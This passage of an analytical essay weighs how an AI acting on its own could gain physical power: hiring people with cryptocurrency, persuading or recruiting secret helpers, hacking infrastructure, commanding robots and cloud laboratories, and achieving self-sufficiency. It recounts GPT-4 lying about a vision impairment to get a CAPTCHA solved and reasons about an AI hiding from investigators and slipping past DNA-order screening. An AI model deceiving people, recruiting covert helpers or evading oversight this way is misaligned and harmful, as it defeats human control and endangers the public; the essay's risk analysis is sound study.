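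Cryptocurrency is the main way around this, because anyone or anything with the secret key to a wallet can spend what is in it. Most landlords and machinery suppliers want ordinary money, and the large exchanges that convert cryptocurrency into ordinary money check identities too. But an AI that hires people for small jobs can pay them in cryptocurrency and leave the conversion to them. RentAHuman, a website where AI agents hire people, pays workers in cryptocurrency when they finish a job, according to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*. Frozen bank accounts are therefore a much more serious obstacle to leasing a workshop than to paying for errands.

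### Errands for software

In 2023, an AI made news for the first time by getting a stranger to do a task. Before OpenAI released GPT-4, the Alignment Research Center tested whether the model could gather resources and avoid being shut down. During the test, GPT-4 asked a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep programs out of websites. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. A researcher operated the website for the model, so the test showed that the lie worked, but not that an AI could hire somebody by itself.

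By 2026 an agent no longer needed a researcher to recruit workers. On RentAHuman, it can search workers' profiles, message them and post jobs with a budget. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) reports that the site claimed more than 776,000 sign-ups. Signing up is free and carries no obligation, but the number suggests that many people don't mind the idea of working for software.

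There is much less evidence of finished jobs. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, examined 303 jobs posted on the site and found that 99 came through the channels meant for programs. According to heise online's *Rent a human*, people write requests too, and some of the tasks are nonsense, probably meant to create publicity. The company's profile at the start-up investor Y Combinator mentions data collection for AI and robotics firms and an experiment with an AI-managed laundromat.

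The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* describes how the WIRED reporter Reece Rogers offered to work for AI agents for $5 an hour and heard from no one. He then applied for jobs. One paid $10 for listening to a podcast and posting about it, but he got no answer. An agent called Adi offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to Anthropic on behalf of an AI start-up. When he hesitated, it sent him ten messages within 24 hours and then emailed him. He tried a third job, but after two days he had earned nothing.

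So the site seems to have more workers than jobs. An AI with some money could probably find people to carry parcels or take photographs in many cities. JURIST notes that the agents on the site usually work for a company or a developer, so a worker who accepts a job there is still mostly dealing with people. Few of these jobs take more than an afternoon, and a worker who became uneasy could stop replying.

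### Persuasion in a single conversation

An AI can pay people only as far as its money goes, so it matters how well it can persuade them without payment. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a persuader, and then rated it again. A control group chatted about a non-political topic.

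AI beat every group of humans, although the researchers tried hard to give the humans a fair chance. They held a tournament with 1,154 online workers and invited roughly the best tenth. They also recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win bonuses of up to £1,000.

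| Persuader | Average shift towards the persuader's side, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers from the tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13–14 |

The coaching lasted eight hours. Debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. Their results improved only slightly, and the improvement could have been due to chance.

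The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters when the researchers made it write as little and as slowly as a debater. It normally answered in under a second with almost 300 words, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, and accurate claims were no more persuasive than inaccurate ones.

The AI's advantage came from saying much more in the same time, so this does not look like the surprisingly effective manipulation that would have worried Ricón. But an AI has no reason to write as slowly as a person, and it can hold thousands of these conversations at once. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. That prediction looks weaker than it did in 2025, though changing one's mind about a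 policy isn't acting against one's interests.

The fourth experiment came closer to measuring action. Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. After a conversation of about ten minutes, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence. The AI had a large advantage over professionals who knew the cause well. But the sums were small, participants had only just received the money, and most of them presumably approved of the charity.

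The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants again five to ten months after the first three experiments, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give. An AI that needed somebody's help for a year would therefore have to keep persuading them.

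### Persuasion over eight weeks

An AI that people use every day could keep persuading them, possibly without telling them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, using a chatbot they built. American voters first used the chatbot for four weeks to get used to it. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for another eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot quietly argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everybody, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The other two groups used an ordinary version, and at the end one of them also had a single conversation in which a chatbot argued openly against their view.

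The eight covert weeks moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. The shift in votes on a proposal to pay everybody $1,500 a month was 1 percentage point for the covert weeks, which is too small to distinguish from zero, and 21 points for the open conversation.

Most people in the covert group rarely encountered the argument. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of their conversations, and the subject never came up for four in ten participants, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. When the chatbot did mention it, it typically spent 54 words on it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. People who had more conversations in which basic income came up didn't change their minds more.

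On average, participants in the covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them, and they were a little less willing to recommend it or keep using it. They did not use it any less during the study.

Velez and colleagues point out that they told the chatbot to be restrained and changed only its instructions. A company that trained a model to persuade, or an AI willing to annoy people, might have more success. Their results suggest that AI is persuasive mainly when people are willing to discuss the subject with it at length. Hackenburg and colleagues mention that an AI also has to get past identity checks on the platforms where it could reach its targets.

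Neither study measured the kind of help Lee had in mind. No participant had to keep a secret, break a law, lie to their family or continue helping after they began to have doubts. The most anyone gave up was a pound. It would be hard to get permission for an experiment that required more of them.

The averages could also mislead in the other direction, because an AI looking for helpers needs only a few unusually willing people and can approach a great many. Suppose one person in a thousand would agree to help with something dubious, and one in a hundred would report the request. To find five helpers, the AI would have to approach about 5,000 people, and about 50 of them would report it. These numbers are invented, but whatever the true rates are, approaching more people would increase helpers and reports in the same proportion.

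Two things could improve the ratio for the AI. Authorities may overlook a report, as the police did with the Philadelphia tip. An AI that already talks with millions of people could also approach only those whose conversations suggest they would agree. The reaction to the loss of GPT-4o gives some idea of who these people might be.

### A campaign, a story and a parade

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it released GPT-5. Users protested so strongly that the company restored the model for paying subscribers within days and kept it there until February 2026. Some users had come to regard the model as a friend or partner. They posted, signed petitions and threatened to cancel their subscriptions. They did all of this legally and openly, and it took some time and perhaps a monthly fee.

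This is modest compared with what Lee says an AI would need, but the campaign helped persuade a company to run GPT-4o on its own computers for about six months when it had meant to withdraw the model, largely because customers were attached to it. GPT-4o had not organised any of this, so an AI that tried to win supporters, as *If Anyone Builds It* imagines, might well achieve more. People who will sign a petition for a model are more promising recruits than strangers, although most would presumably refuse to commit a crime for it.

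The other two events that Yudkowsky and Soares mention are weaker evidence. The storytelling event came from AI Village, a project in which several AI agents work together in public on goals that people set. In 2025 the agents had to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. They wrote it, chose a park in San Francisco and sent invitations, and 23 people came. A human volunteer had to host the event at the park. The guests gave up an evening for something enjoyable and a little historic, and they knew that AI agents had invited them.

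The Halloween parade in Dublin on 31 October 2024 drew a much larger crowd. Yudkowsky and Soares put it at hundreds of people, while press reports at the time put it at thousands. They came because a Halloween events website that used AI to help write its pages had announced a parade that nobody had planned. The site's owner also employed human writers and called the listing a mistake, so it's unclear how much a language model contributed. People spent an hour or two on it and went home when the police told them there was no parade.

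The parade shows how easily false information can bring a lot of people out for one evening. They didn't need to be loyal to anyone, because they all believed they were doing something ordinary. For the same reason, this method works only for things people already want to do, and only until they learn that the information is false.

### People who recruit from a distance

Human organisations have long recruited helpers from a distance, and their experience is the best available evidence about prolonged, risky cooperation. Yudkowsky and Soares mention one example, jailed crime bosses. In May 2006, imprisoned leaders of the First Capital Command, a Brazilian gang that began in a prison, ordered attacks on the police across the state of São Paulo, and dozens of officers died.

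Prison can also be a source of power for such leaders. The political economist David Skarbek argues that the Mexican Mafia, a prison gang in California, can collect money from drug dealers on the street because the dealers expect to be jailed sooner or later, and the gang can hurt them there. The gang's power on the street therefore depends on its physical power in prison. An AI could threaten to reveal people's secrets or stop paying them, but it has no equivalent to that physical power, so comparing it to a crime boss overstates its power.

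Russian intelligence services and their associates come closer to an AI's position when they recruit people online to commit sabotage in Europe, because the recruits often never meet the person giving the orders. In March 2024, for example, men working for Russia's Wagner Group set fire to a warehouse in east London that held supplies for Ukraine. The police arrested their organiser, Dylan Earl, about three weeks later, while he was planning further crimes, and in 2025 a court sentenced him to 17 years in prison. In Poland, a court convicted 14 members of a sabotage network in December 2023, before they had carried out their most serious plans. But Polish authorities said that two men suspected of damaging a railway line in November 2025 had already escaped to Belarus.

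Court cases show that a stranger can get somebody to commit a serious crime through messages and a promise of money. We can't use them to work out how often such recruits fail, because they leave out the attacks that nobody traced. The recruits tend to be amateurs, and the police often find them within weeks or months. This does little harm to the Russian services, since their officers are safe in Russia and can recruit somebody else. Arrests would be a bigger problem for an AI in hiding if each one gave investigators messages and payments that might lead back to it. The Russian services also need each recruit only once, because they want damage, whereas someone who builds or maintains something for an AI has to stay reliable and avoid arrest.

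North Korea has had more success at getting people to cooperate for long periods. Its government places technology workers in remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities, and the workers need people in the target country to help them appear local. In 2020 a stranger on LinkedIn asked Christina Chapman, who lived in the United States, to be the American face of a company. She helped North Korean workers for about three years and kept their employers' laptops running in her home so that the workers seemed to be in the country. According to the US Justice Department, the scheme deceived more than 300 American companies and brought in over $17 million. A court sentenced Chapman to eight and a half years in prison in 2025.

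This is the closest known case to what an escaped AI would need. The workers earned money remotely, under other people's names, from employers who never met them, and a co-conspirator recruited online helped them for years. So Lee's claim is too strong if it means that nobody would give this kind of help to a stranger they know only online. But the operation had state backing and thousands of human workers who could do the jobs well enough to keep them. It earned a good income but did not give North Korea control of any of the companies.

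### The levels of influence this reaches

AI agents can already get people to carry out single physical tasks. They have had people solve a puzzle, paint a mural and hold a party. Money makes this easier but isn't always necessary.

AI agents can also direct sustained work, but so far only with a company that holds the lease, employs the staff and covers the losses. No AI is known to have kept people working for it over months without such a backer. The main obstacles in 2026 seem to be that agents earn too little and manage too poorly, and better models are likely to improve both. Better models won't remove identity checks, but Chapman's case shows that one willing person can get a remote worker past many of them.

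All of this falls far short of lasting control. For that, an AI would need people who keep obeying it after they know what it is doing and while others are trying to stop it, and neither wages nor ten minutes of persuasion have been shown to produce such obedience. Catastrophic damage is harder to judge, because a few helpers in the right positions might be enough to cause it, and the persuasion studies don't cover such people. Lee's prediction about secret helpers has held up so far, though there is no known case of an AI seriously trying to recruit them.

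## Machines and laboratories reached over a network

Loyal human helpers are hard to recruit. An AI has to pay or persuade them, and they may become uneasy and call the police. It would need far fewer of them if it could command enough machines over the internet. Hackers have known for years how to stop machines this way, but getting machines to do useful work for whoever sends the commands is much harder and usually still requires human help.

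### Breaking a machine and using one

Lee's article in Understanding AI describes three hacks that a cybersecurity expert named to him as the most important of the previous 15 years. Stuxnet, released in 2010 and widely believed to be the work of the US or Israeli government, slowed Iran's uranium enrichment. In 2015 hackers with suspected ties to Russia attacked computers that controlled part of Ukraine's electricity grid. About 200,000 people lost power, but utility workers bypassed the computers and restored it within a few hours. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of the Colonial Pipeline, which carries petrol from Texas to the southeastern United States. The pipeline stopped for a few days, and some states briefly ran short of fuel.

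In each case the attackers stopped or damaged machines but never gained the use of them, as a 2014 commenter noted of Stuxnet. The hackers in Ukraine, for example, gained no electricity. The Colonial attackers came closest to gaining something, because the company paid them a ransom of about 75 bitcoin, then worth $4.4 million. The US Justice Department seized most of the bitcoin about a month later.

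A machine runs only while many conditions hold at once, so stopping it is easier than using it. An attacker can stop it by disrupting one condition once, but to use it, the attacker must maintain all of them until the work is done, even though the owner has noticed that the machine is behaving oddly.

*Contra EY*, a 2022 reply to Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, quotes a commenter called anonymousaisafety on the popular idea that an AI could "just" hack a factory and make it produce something else. According to the commenter, no factory on Earth runs entirely without people. Even a highly automated factory makes a specific product, and someone has to adjust the machinery by hand before it can make another. People also bring in the raw materials, move half-finished goods between production lines and test the results. 3D printers don't solve the problem, since they handle only certain shapes and materials,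 and someone usually has to clean up the parts and bolt them together.

An AI that broke into a machine shop's controls could immediately ruin the part on the lathe. To make a part of its own, it would need the right metal in the lathe and a person to remove the finished part. The commenter adds that persuading or buying out the owner would not save much time, because workers would still have to refit the production lines.

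Even sabotage can require more than software. Iran's enrichment plant was not connected to the internet, so somebody had to carry Stuxnet inside, knowingly or not. The *New York Times* reported in 2011 that Stuxnet's makers had first tested it in Israel on centrifuges of the same type. An AI trying to repeat the attack would need someone to carry the software in and somewhere to test it, and sceptics doubt that it could get either.

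The distinction matters least for weapons, because they are used to break other things. Lee thinks one of the most plausible existential risks from AI is that militaries will build more and more automated drones, and that the systems controlling them will go wrong or be hacked. He was reassured that the US military had publicly committed not to put AI in control of nuclear weapons, and hoped other nuclear powers would do the same.

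### Attacks on infrastructure in 2026

Based on his three cases, Lee thinks such attacks could become 100 times as common and ten times as damaging and still be only a nuisance. A rough calculation supports him, at least for electricity. A hundredfold increase on three attacks in 15 years would mean 20 a year. If each one cut off power to two million people for six hours, the total loss would be 240 million person-hours a year. The US Energy Information Administration found that the average American customer went without power for about five and a half hours in 2022, or well over a billion person-hours in total.

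The calculation assumes that the attacks come one at a time and that crews can restore power by hand. Twenty attacks on one winter night would be far worse than twenty spread over a year, and so would a single attack that destroyed equipment for which there were no spares.

In July 2026, hackers targeted water systems in several US states. *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge* (Lyngaas, 2026) reports that some utilities told customers to boil their water and switched to manual operation. At about the same time, Iran-linked hackers reportedly shut down a small British power plant for four days. *Iranian hackers shut UK power plant for four days* (Ynet, 2026) describes this as probably the first attack of its kind, though officials said it did not threaten the wider grid.

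In August, US agencies warned that hackers were using AI-generated scripts against industrial controllers, the small computers that run pumps and monitor processes. Greig (2026), in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*, reports that the agencies named equipment damage as a possible result, but they described attackers who were still looking for exposed controllers and developing their tools. According to Sabin (2026), in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack*, the same type of controller had played a key role in the attacks on water systems, so AI may well have helped there. Experts told Sabin that attackers once might have had to buy such a device or study its manuals before targeting it, and that AI now saves them much of that time.

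In October, attackers switched on the defrost function of refrigerators at hundreds of French supermarkets overnight, as Martin (2026) reports in *Cyberattack disrupts refrigeration at hundreds of French supermarkets*. Some refrigerators went above 50°C, according to Ruberry (2026) in *Cyberattack destroys food at hundreds of French grocery stores*. The French government counted 700 affected stores but saw no risk to the country's food supply, the Associated Press reported in *Cyberattack targeting refrigeration systems hits 700 supermarkets* (2026). It is unclear whether the attackers used AI. The refrigerators carried out the attackers' valid command, but the attack achieved nothing beyond spoiling food.

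The affected controllers reportedly came from a single Danish manufacturer and ran older versions of its software. The Browns Ferry problem helped the attackers here, because the shared equipment let one attack hit shops in separate retail groups on the same night.

These attacks caused limited damage, but at least three attacks with physical effects in about three months is a much faster rate than one in five years. The comparison exaggerates the increase because Lee's list included only the most important cases. Hostile states were also already attacking infrastructure heavily before the autumn. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) handled 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its suppliers between January and May 2026, according to Computer Weekly, and traced three-quarters of such attacks over the past year to states.

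The rise in attacks run largely by AI is more recent. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in late September software makers were fixing flaws at record rates, but nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September. Attackers were combining automated hacking tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other models. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the tools work quickly, search exhaustively and learn immediately from their failures. But they exploited only familiar weaknesses, and ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks the agency saw.

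On 5 December the FBI published a similar warning, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026). "Super intelligence" here means AI in general, because a Trump administration order tells agencies to use that term, as Skinner (2026) explains in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*. The FBI describes attackers who have automated several stages of a break-in, from scouting a network to copying data out of it. The attackers' targets include several critical infrastructure sectors, but the harm the FBI describes is stolen data rather than damaged machinery.

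Lee's judgement has therefore held up so far. AI has made break-ins cheaper and more frequent much faster than it has worsened physical damage. The NCSC does not expect this gap to last. Its November statement, *Cyber chief*, forecasts AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years.

The NCSC says these attacks are noisy and easy to detect. That may be the most important detail for an AI acting on its own, because an AI in hiding might not survive being caught, whereas a criminal gang that fails at one break-in can start another. The agency warns that future tools may be stealthier.

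### Robots and vehicles

A robot can in principle load the lathe, so robots seem a better way to use machines. But in 2023 Lee thought there were too few of them, and that most could do only one job in one factory. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in use at the end of 2024, compared with more than three billion human workers. The great majority of these robots are still arms fixed to a factory floor.

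Humanoid robots are far rarer. The research firm Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 in 2025. One of the longest factory trials took place at BMW's plant in South Carolina, where robots from the start-up Figure loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts over about eleven months. The robots did useful work, but they repeated one task in a place people had prepared for them.

*Contra EY* dismissed the idea of a robot army in 2022 partly because the most impressive robots were running pre-programmed routines on courses that people had designed. That objection is much weaker now, because in 2025 the start-up Physical Intelligence had robots tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes they had never been in, although they often failed. The post's complaint about batteries still largely applies, since most humanoids run for only a few hours on a charge.

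Self-driving vehicles have advanced further. Waymo had about 2,500 driverless taxis in American cities in late 2025. Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston that year with nobody in the cab, though it soon put an observer back in at the truck maker's request. These services now cast doubt on one part of Lee's claim, that few if any robots could drive delivery trucks.

Language models can help connect software to such machines. In August 2025 Anthropic ran an experiment called Project Fetch, in which eight employees, none of them robotics experts, tried to get robot dogs to fetch a beach ball. Anthropic split them at random into two teams of four and let only one team use Claude. The teams first steered the robots with the manufacturer's controller, then had to connect their own computers to the robots and their sensors, and finally tried to make the robots find and fetch the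 ball on their own.

The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, and the other team completed six. On the tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Claude helped most with connecting to the robot and reading its sensors, where the other team struggled with conflicting advice online. Neither team got a robot to fetch the ball entirely by itself, and the Claude team's robot nearly ran into the other team's table. Because there was only one team with Claude and one without, some of the difference may have come from who was on each team. The model was Claude Opus 4.1, and the much more capable models of late 2026 would probably do better.

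In October 2025, Andon Labs, the company behind the AI-run shops, had several models directly control a robot vacuum cleaner and run office errands, such as finding the butter and bringing it to somebody. The best model completed 40% of the tasks, while people controlling the same robot completed 95%. Since the hardware was the same, the shortfall came from the models' poor sense of space and of what was going on around them. Better models could fix that without new hardware.

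Whether an AI could take control of other people's robots depends on who controls the connection, and some manufacturers have secured it poorly. In February 2026, *The Verge* reported that a man had used Claude to help him steer his new DJI vacuum cleaner with a game controller. He found that the company's servers also gave him access to about 7,000 machines belonging to other people, including live pictures from inside their homes. DJI then fixed the flaw. He had not been trying to break into anything, which suggests that a determined AI could find more such flaws. An AI with access to those vacuum cleaners could see inside many homes, but it could use them to carry almost nothing.

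A fleet with one owner can also stop all at once. When a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars sent the company's remote staff so many requests to confirm what to do that some cars were left blocking junctions, and Waymo suspended the service. Waymo says its staff can respond to a car's requests and suggest a path, but the car's own software does the driving. An AI that took over the staff's computers could seriously disrupt traffic, but would find it hard to send the cars wherever it liked.

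Some robots are sold with a service that lets a person operate them remotely. When 1X put its Neo household robot on sale in 2025, it said that its employees could take over for chores the robot had not learned, if the owner agreed. An AI could use the same controls if the company let it. The easiest way for an AI to gain control of many robots is for a company to assign it that work, just as a manufacturer might assign an AI to run its purchasing.

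### Laboratories that take orders online

Customers of a cloud laboratory specify experiments through software, and the laboratory's instruments and staff carry them out. Customers may never visit. This is close to ideal for an AI, because the laboratory already has the equipment and a reason to follow a stranger's instructions. It also measures the results, so the AI would not depend on photographs from a hired helper.

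Laboratories operated over a network still rely on people for some of the physical work. At Emerald Cloud Lab, one of the best-known, software schedules the work, but technicians carry samples between many of the instruments. In 2023, chemists at Carnegie Mellon University published Coscientist, a system based on GPT-4 that planned chemical reactions and wrote the instructions for the laboratory robots. It made the decisions itself, but people had to move the sample plates by hand.

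In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported a much larger experiment. GPT-5 designed experiments to lower the cost of making a protein without living cells, Ginkgo's automated laboratory ran them, and the model used the results to design the next round. Over six rounds, the model and laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures and cut the production cost by 40% compared with the previous best. People still prepared materials and supervised the system, and the experiment covered only one standard test protein.

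Ginkgo's system checked that the machines could physically carry out each design before running it. Such a check can't detect bad intentions, so a laboratory has to rely on knowing its customers and on staff who review their requests. OpenAI was a known partner with a contract, so the experiment provides little evidence of what the laboratory would have accepted from an unknown company.

Suppliers of synthetic DNA have more experience of checking orders for danger, and their record is mixed. Many compare each order with a list of hazardous sequences and ask who the customer is. In 2023 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with the FBI's knowledge, placed disguised orders that these checks were meant to stop, and received the material from 36 of 38 suppliers. This result is evidence against relying on screening alone. It does not measure how often an AI would succeed,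 because the researchers ordered through an existing organisation and knew what to do with the material.

An AI also has to interpret its results correctly. In 2023 a laboratory at Berkeley called the A-Lab, which used AI to choose recipes and robots to mix and heat powders, reported making 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. Other chemists re-examined the measurements and argued that the automated analysis had misinterpreted them, and that the lab had discovered no new materials. Unlike the AI in the machine shop example, the A-Lab got its data from instruments and did not have to rely on people to report honestly, but it still seems to have drawn the wrong conclusions.

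### Novices at the bench

Without a robotic laboratory, an AI would need a person to do the work. That person might have no training, as in Yudkowsky's story, where a hired stranger mixes materials that arrive by post. Two studies published in February 2026 tested how much language models help untrained people, and their results differed.

The research organisation Active Site ran an eight-week randomised trial with 153 novices in the summer of 2025. They attempted five laboratory tasks that together stood in for building a virus. Half could use language models and the internet, while the other half could use only the internet. The researchers set out their analysis in advance, and the people judging the results did not know which group each participant was in.

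Only four of the 77 people in the group with language models (5.2%) completed the core set of tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the other group (6.6%). These numbers are too small for the difference to be meaningful. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. In growing cells, for example, 69% succeeded against 55%, a difference that could just barely be due to chance. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that a model made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from slightly less likely to more than twice as likely.

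In the other study, novices worked at a computer on biology problems, some of which took hours. Novices with language models were about four times as accurate as those without, and they beat experts on most of the tests for which the researchers had expert scores.

So the models gave novices knowledge they could use on a screen, but much less of what they needed at a lab bench. That presumably includes manual skill and the ability to notice when a dish looks wrong in a way the instructions don't mention. Novices who miss such a problem will not ask the model about it.

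Both studies used models that are now more than a year old. The trial tested a model as an assistant that waits for questions. An AI with its own purpose could instead watch through a camera and interrupt. It could also hire a trained technician, who would not need teaching but would be more likely to recognise what the work was for.

### When thought can replace experiment

All these channels use equipment that already exists. The most ambitious claim about an AI without a body is that it could design something decisive, such as a machine that builds other machines, and get it right with little or no testing. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) names three barriers to new technology: intellectual, resource and experimental.

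The intellectual barrier is that some ideas are hard to find even for a superintelligence. A design or proof may be easy to check but take an enormous search to discover. Nielsen points out that an AI could be far cleverer than any person and still be far from knowing everything.

The resource barrier is that some discoveries need expensive things. The physicists who looked for the Higgs boson were very clever, but they still had to build a huge particle accelerator. Intelligence can lower this barrier without removing it. For example, better detectors probably made the search cheaper. Intelligence may also help somebody get the resources faster.

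People argue about the experimental barrier more than any other. Nielsen argues that even with a perfect theory of physics and unlimited computing power, we would still be surprisingly bad at medicine, because the human body depends on accidents of evolution. We might work out from theory alone that something like DNA is possible, but we would have to examine people to learn that they are made with it. The same is true of the climate, psychology and any other subject where the facts depend on history.

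Thought can replace experiment where people already have a very accurate theory that includes the relevant facts. Nielsen's example is public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages. Its inventors discovered it by thinking about ideas that others had already worked out. Water, which Yarvin also used as an example, is a harder case. As far as Nielsen knew in 2023, nobody had managed to derive the equations for how it flows from those that govern its molecules. He still expects that existing theories contain many useful phenomena nobody has noticed and that a superintelligence would find a good number of them.

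AlphaFold 2 learned to predict protein structures from roughly 170,000 structures that laboratories had measured over half a century. It predicts in minutes what used to take a biologist months to measure, so people who think an AI could skip the laboratory often cite it. But its predictions depend on those earlier experiments, and nobody has a comparable collection of working nanomachines for an AI to learn from.

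### How much trial and error a new technology needs

*Contra EY* predicts that an AI would need at least 30 years before it could rely on robots instead of people, because a protein-based nanofactory would have to be developed from almost nothing. The post's examples of technologies that started this way took decades to reach mass production. The Wright brothers took four years to build a working aircraft, and mass production took another 23. Messenger RNA vaccines took 36 years from the first laboratory synthesis to mass manufacture. Other projects went much faster. Lockheed designed and built the P-80 jet in 143 days, and Moderna produced its first batch of Covid vaccine 45 days after scientists had sequenced the virus. The post argues that these faster projects all built on decades of earlier work.

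The development times on the second list depend heavily on where one starts counting. The post gives the atomic bomb 40 years, starting from Einstein's theory of relativity, but it took less than seven from the discovery of nuclear fission at the end of 1938. One commenter on *Contra EY* made the same objection about submarines. The post gives them 63 years, although hardly anyone was working on them for much of that time, and the commenter thought it fairer to start when people began trying in earnest. Several entries also end with mass production or low cost, but an AI that needed only one working device could stop much earlier.

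The commenter also argued that an AI today would start with much more knowledge. In 1760 it might have needed 80 years of experiments just to learn that matter consists of atoms, which it can now read in a textbook. It could also choose designs whose behavior is easy to predict, for example by building from many simple, well-understood proteins. This seems to be the best reply to the experimental barrier. An AI does not have to understand all of biology if it can find one area that existing theory covers well and build there, much as engineers use standard parts.

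Nobody knows whether such a corner contains anything powerful enough to matter. *Contra EY* predicts that an AI would spend decades managing experiments to fill the gaps in human knowledge of proteins. Neither side can settle the question by argument, because the answer depends on unknown facts about chemistry.

The length of the wait also depends on how many rounds of testing the AI needs, one after another, and how long each round takes, which people in this dispute often conflate. If a technology needs 30 rounds and each takes three weeks, as a round of well-automated chemistry might, the AI finishes in under two years. If each round requires a new machine that takes six months to build, it needs 15 years. Greater intelligence can reduce the number of rounds by letting the AI learn more from each one, and more money can let it run more tests at once within a round, but neither can do much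 about a part that takes six months to arrive.

The GPT-5 experiment gives modest support to both sides. The model needed six rounds and tens of thousands of tests to make a known process 40% cheaper, so it did not succeed by reasoning alone. But it ran those tests faster than any human team could with pipettes.

Another commenter accepted that an AI would need a lot of trial and error, but doubted that it would be as slow as people. The commenter thought the need for secrecy might be a big constraint, and that with human cooperation an AI could work significantly faster than human researchers. This fits the evidence from laboratories well. OpenAI's model could openly order 36,000 tests because its developer had arranged it, which an AI that had to hide what it was making couldn't do.

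One reader thought humanity would last less than a year after the release of an AI that could plan as well as most accountants. The reader promised a long explanation of how the robots and research would work but later deactivated their account, and nobody in the thread seems to have seen the finished explanation.

*Contra EY* expects AI to turn on people eventually, but only once it no longer needs them. It predicts AI with general human ability around 2040, followed by decades in which the AI persuades people to let it manage supply chains and run complex experiments for their own benefit. In this scenario, the AI gets past the resource and experimental barriers because people give it access. Some companies have already begun giving models laboratories to work with.

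## Dependence on people for power, chips and repair

*Contra EY* predicts that an AI would tolerate people for decades because it would still need them to operate factories and laboratories and to keep its own computers running. In 2026 every AI runs on hardware that people power, repair and replace.

Self-sufficiency is an AI's ability to keep its computers powered, repaired and replaced without human workers. An AI that lacks it can't long outlive the people who look after it, and making enemies of them is risky. Nearly every route to lasting control faces this obstacle, because an AI needs electricity whether it gained its position by hacking or by persuasion.

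Cotra, whose estimates Karnofsky used, proposed a stricter version in January 2026 in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. She counts an AI population as fully self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. Reaching this milestone depends on what people have installed as well as on what AI can do. An AI might be able to run a power plant through robots, but the plant would probably stop if nobody had put the robots there.

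### From the data centre to the mine

The data centre itself needs surprisingly few people once it is running. Skinner (2026), in *How many jobs do data centers create?*, collected the companies' own plans for several new sites:

| Site | Construction jobs | Permanent jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, El Paso, Texas | more than 4,000 at the peak | more than 300 |
| Amazon, northwest Louisiana | 2,250 | 750 |
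| Microsoft, Pecos, Texas | more than 6,000 at the peak | hundreds |

A data center's permanent staff include network operators, maintenance workers and security officers. Companies do not seem to expect to run data centers without them soon. *Tech companies enlist colleges to help them train data center workers* (Valley, 2026) reports that Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft and Oracle are working with colleges to train more technicians.

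A few hundred people can run a huge site only because many others supply it with electricity and parts. Electrical equipment is especially slow to replace. *Counting Atoms*, a website about the materials behind data centres, gives a wait of 128 to 144 weeks for a power transformer and 44 weeks or more for switchgear, which controls and protects the circuits. Only three companies make the large gas turbines that developers want for many new sites, and their order books are full until 2029. These waits are long partly because so many customers are queuing, so an AI that controlled the factories could shorten its own wait by putting itself first. The factories would still need their workers.

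Chips are even harder to make without people. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with Cotra, Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. *The Silicon Leash*, a blog post, concludes that even a superintelligence could not design away the need for this knowledge, for factories that cost $20–40 billion, or for the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon and which only one company makes.

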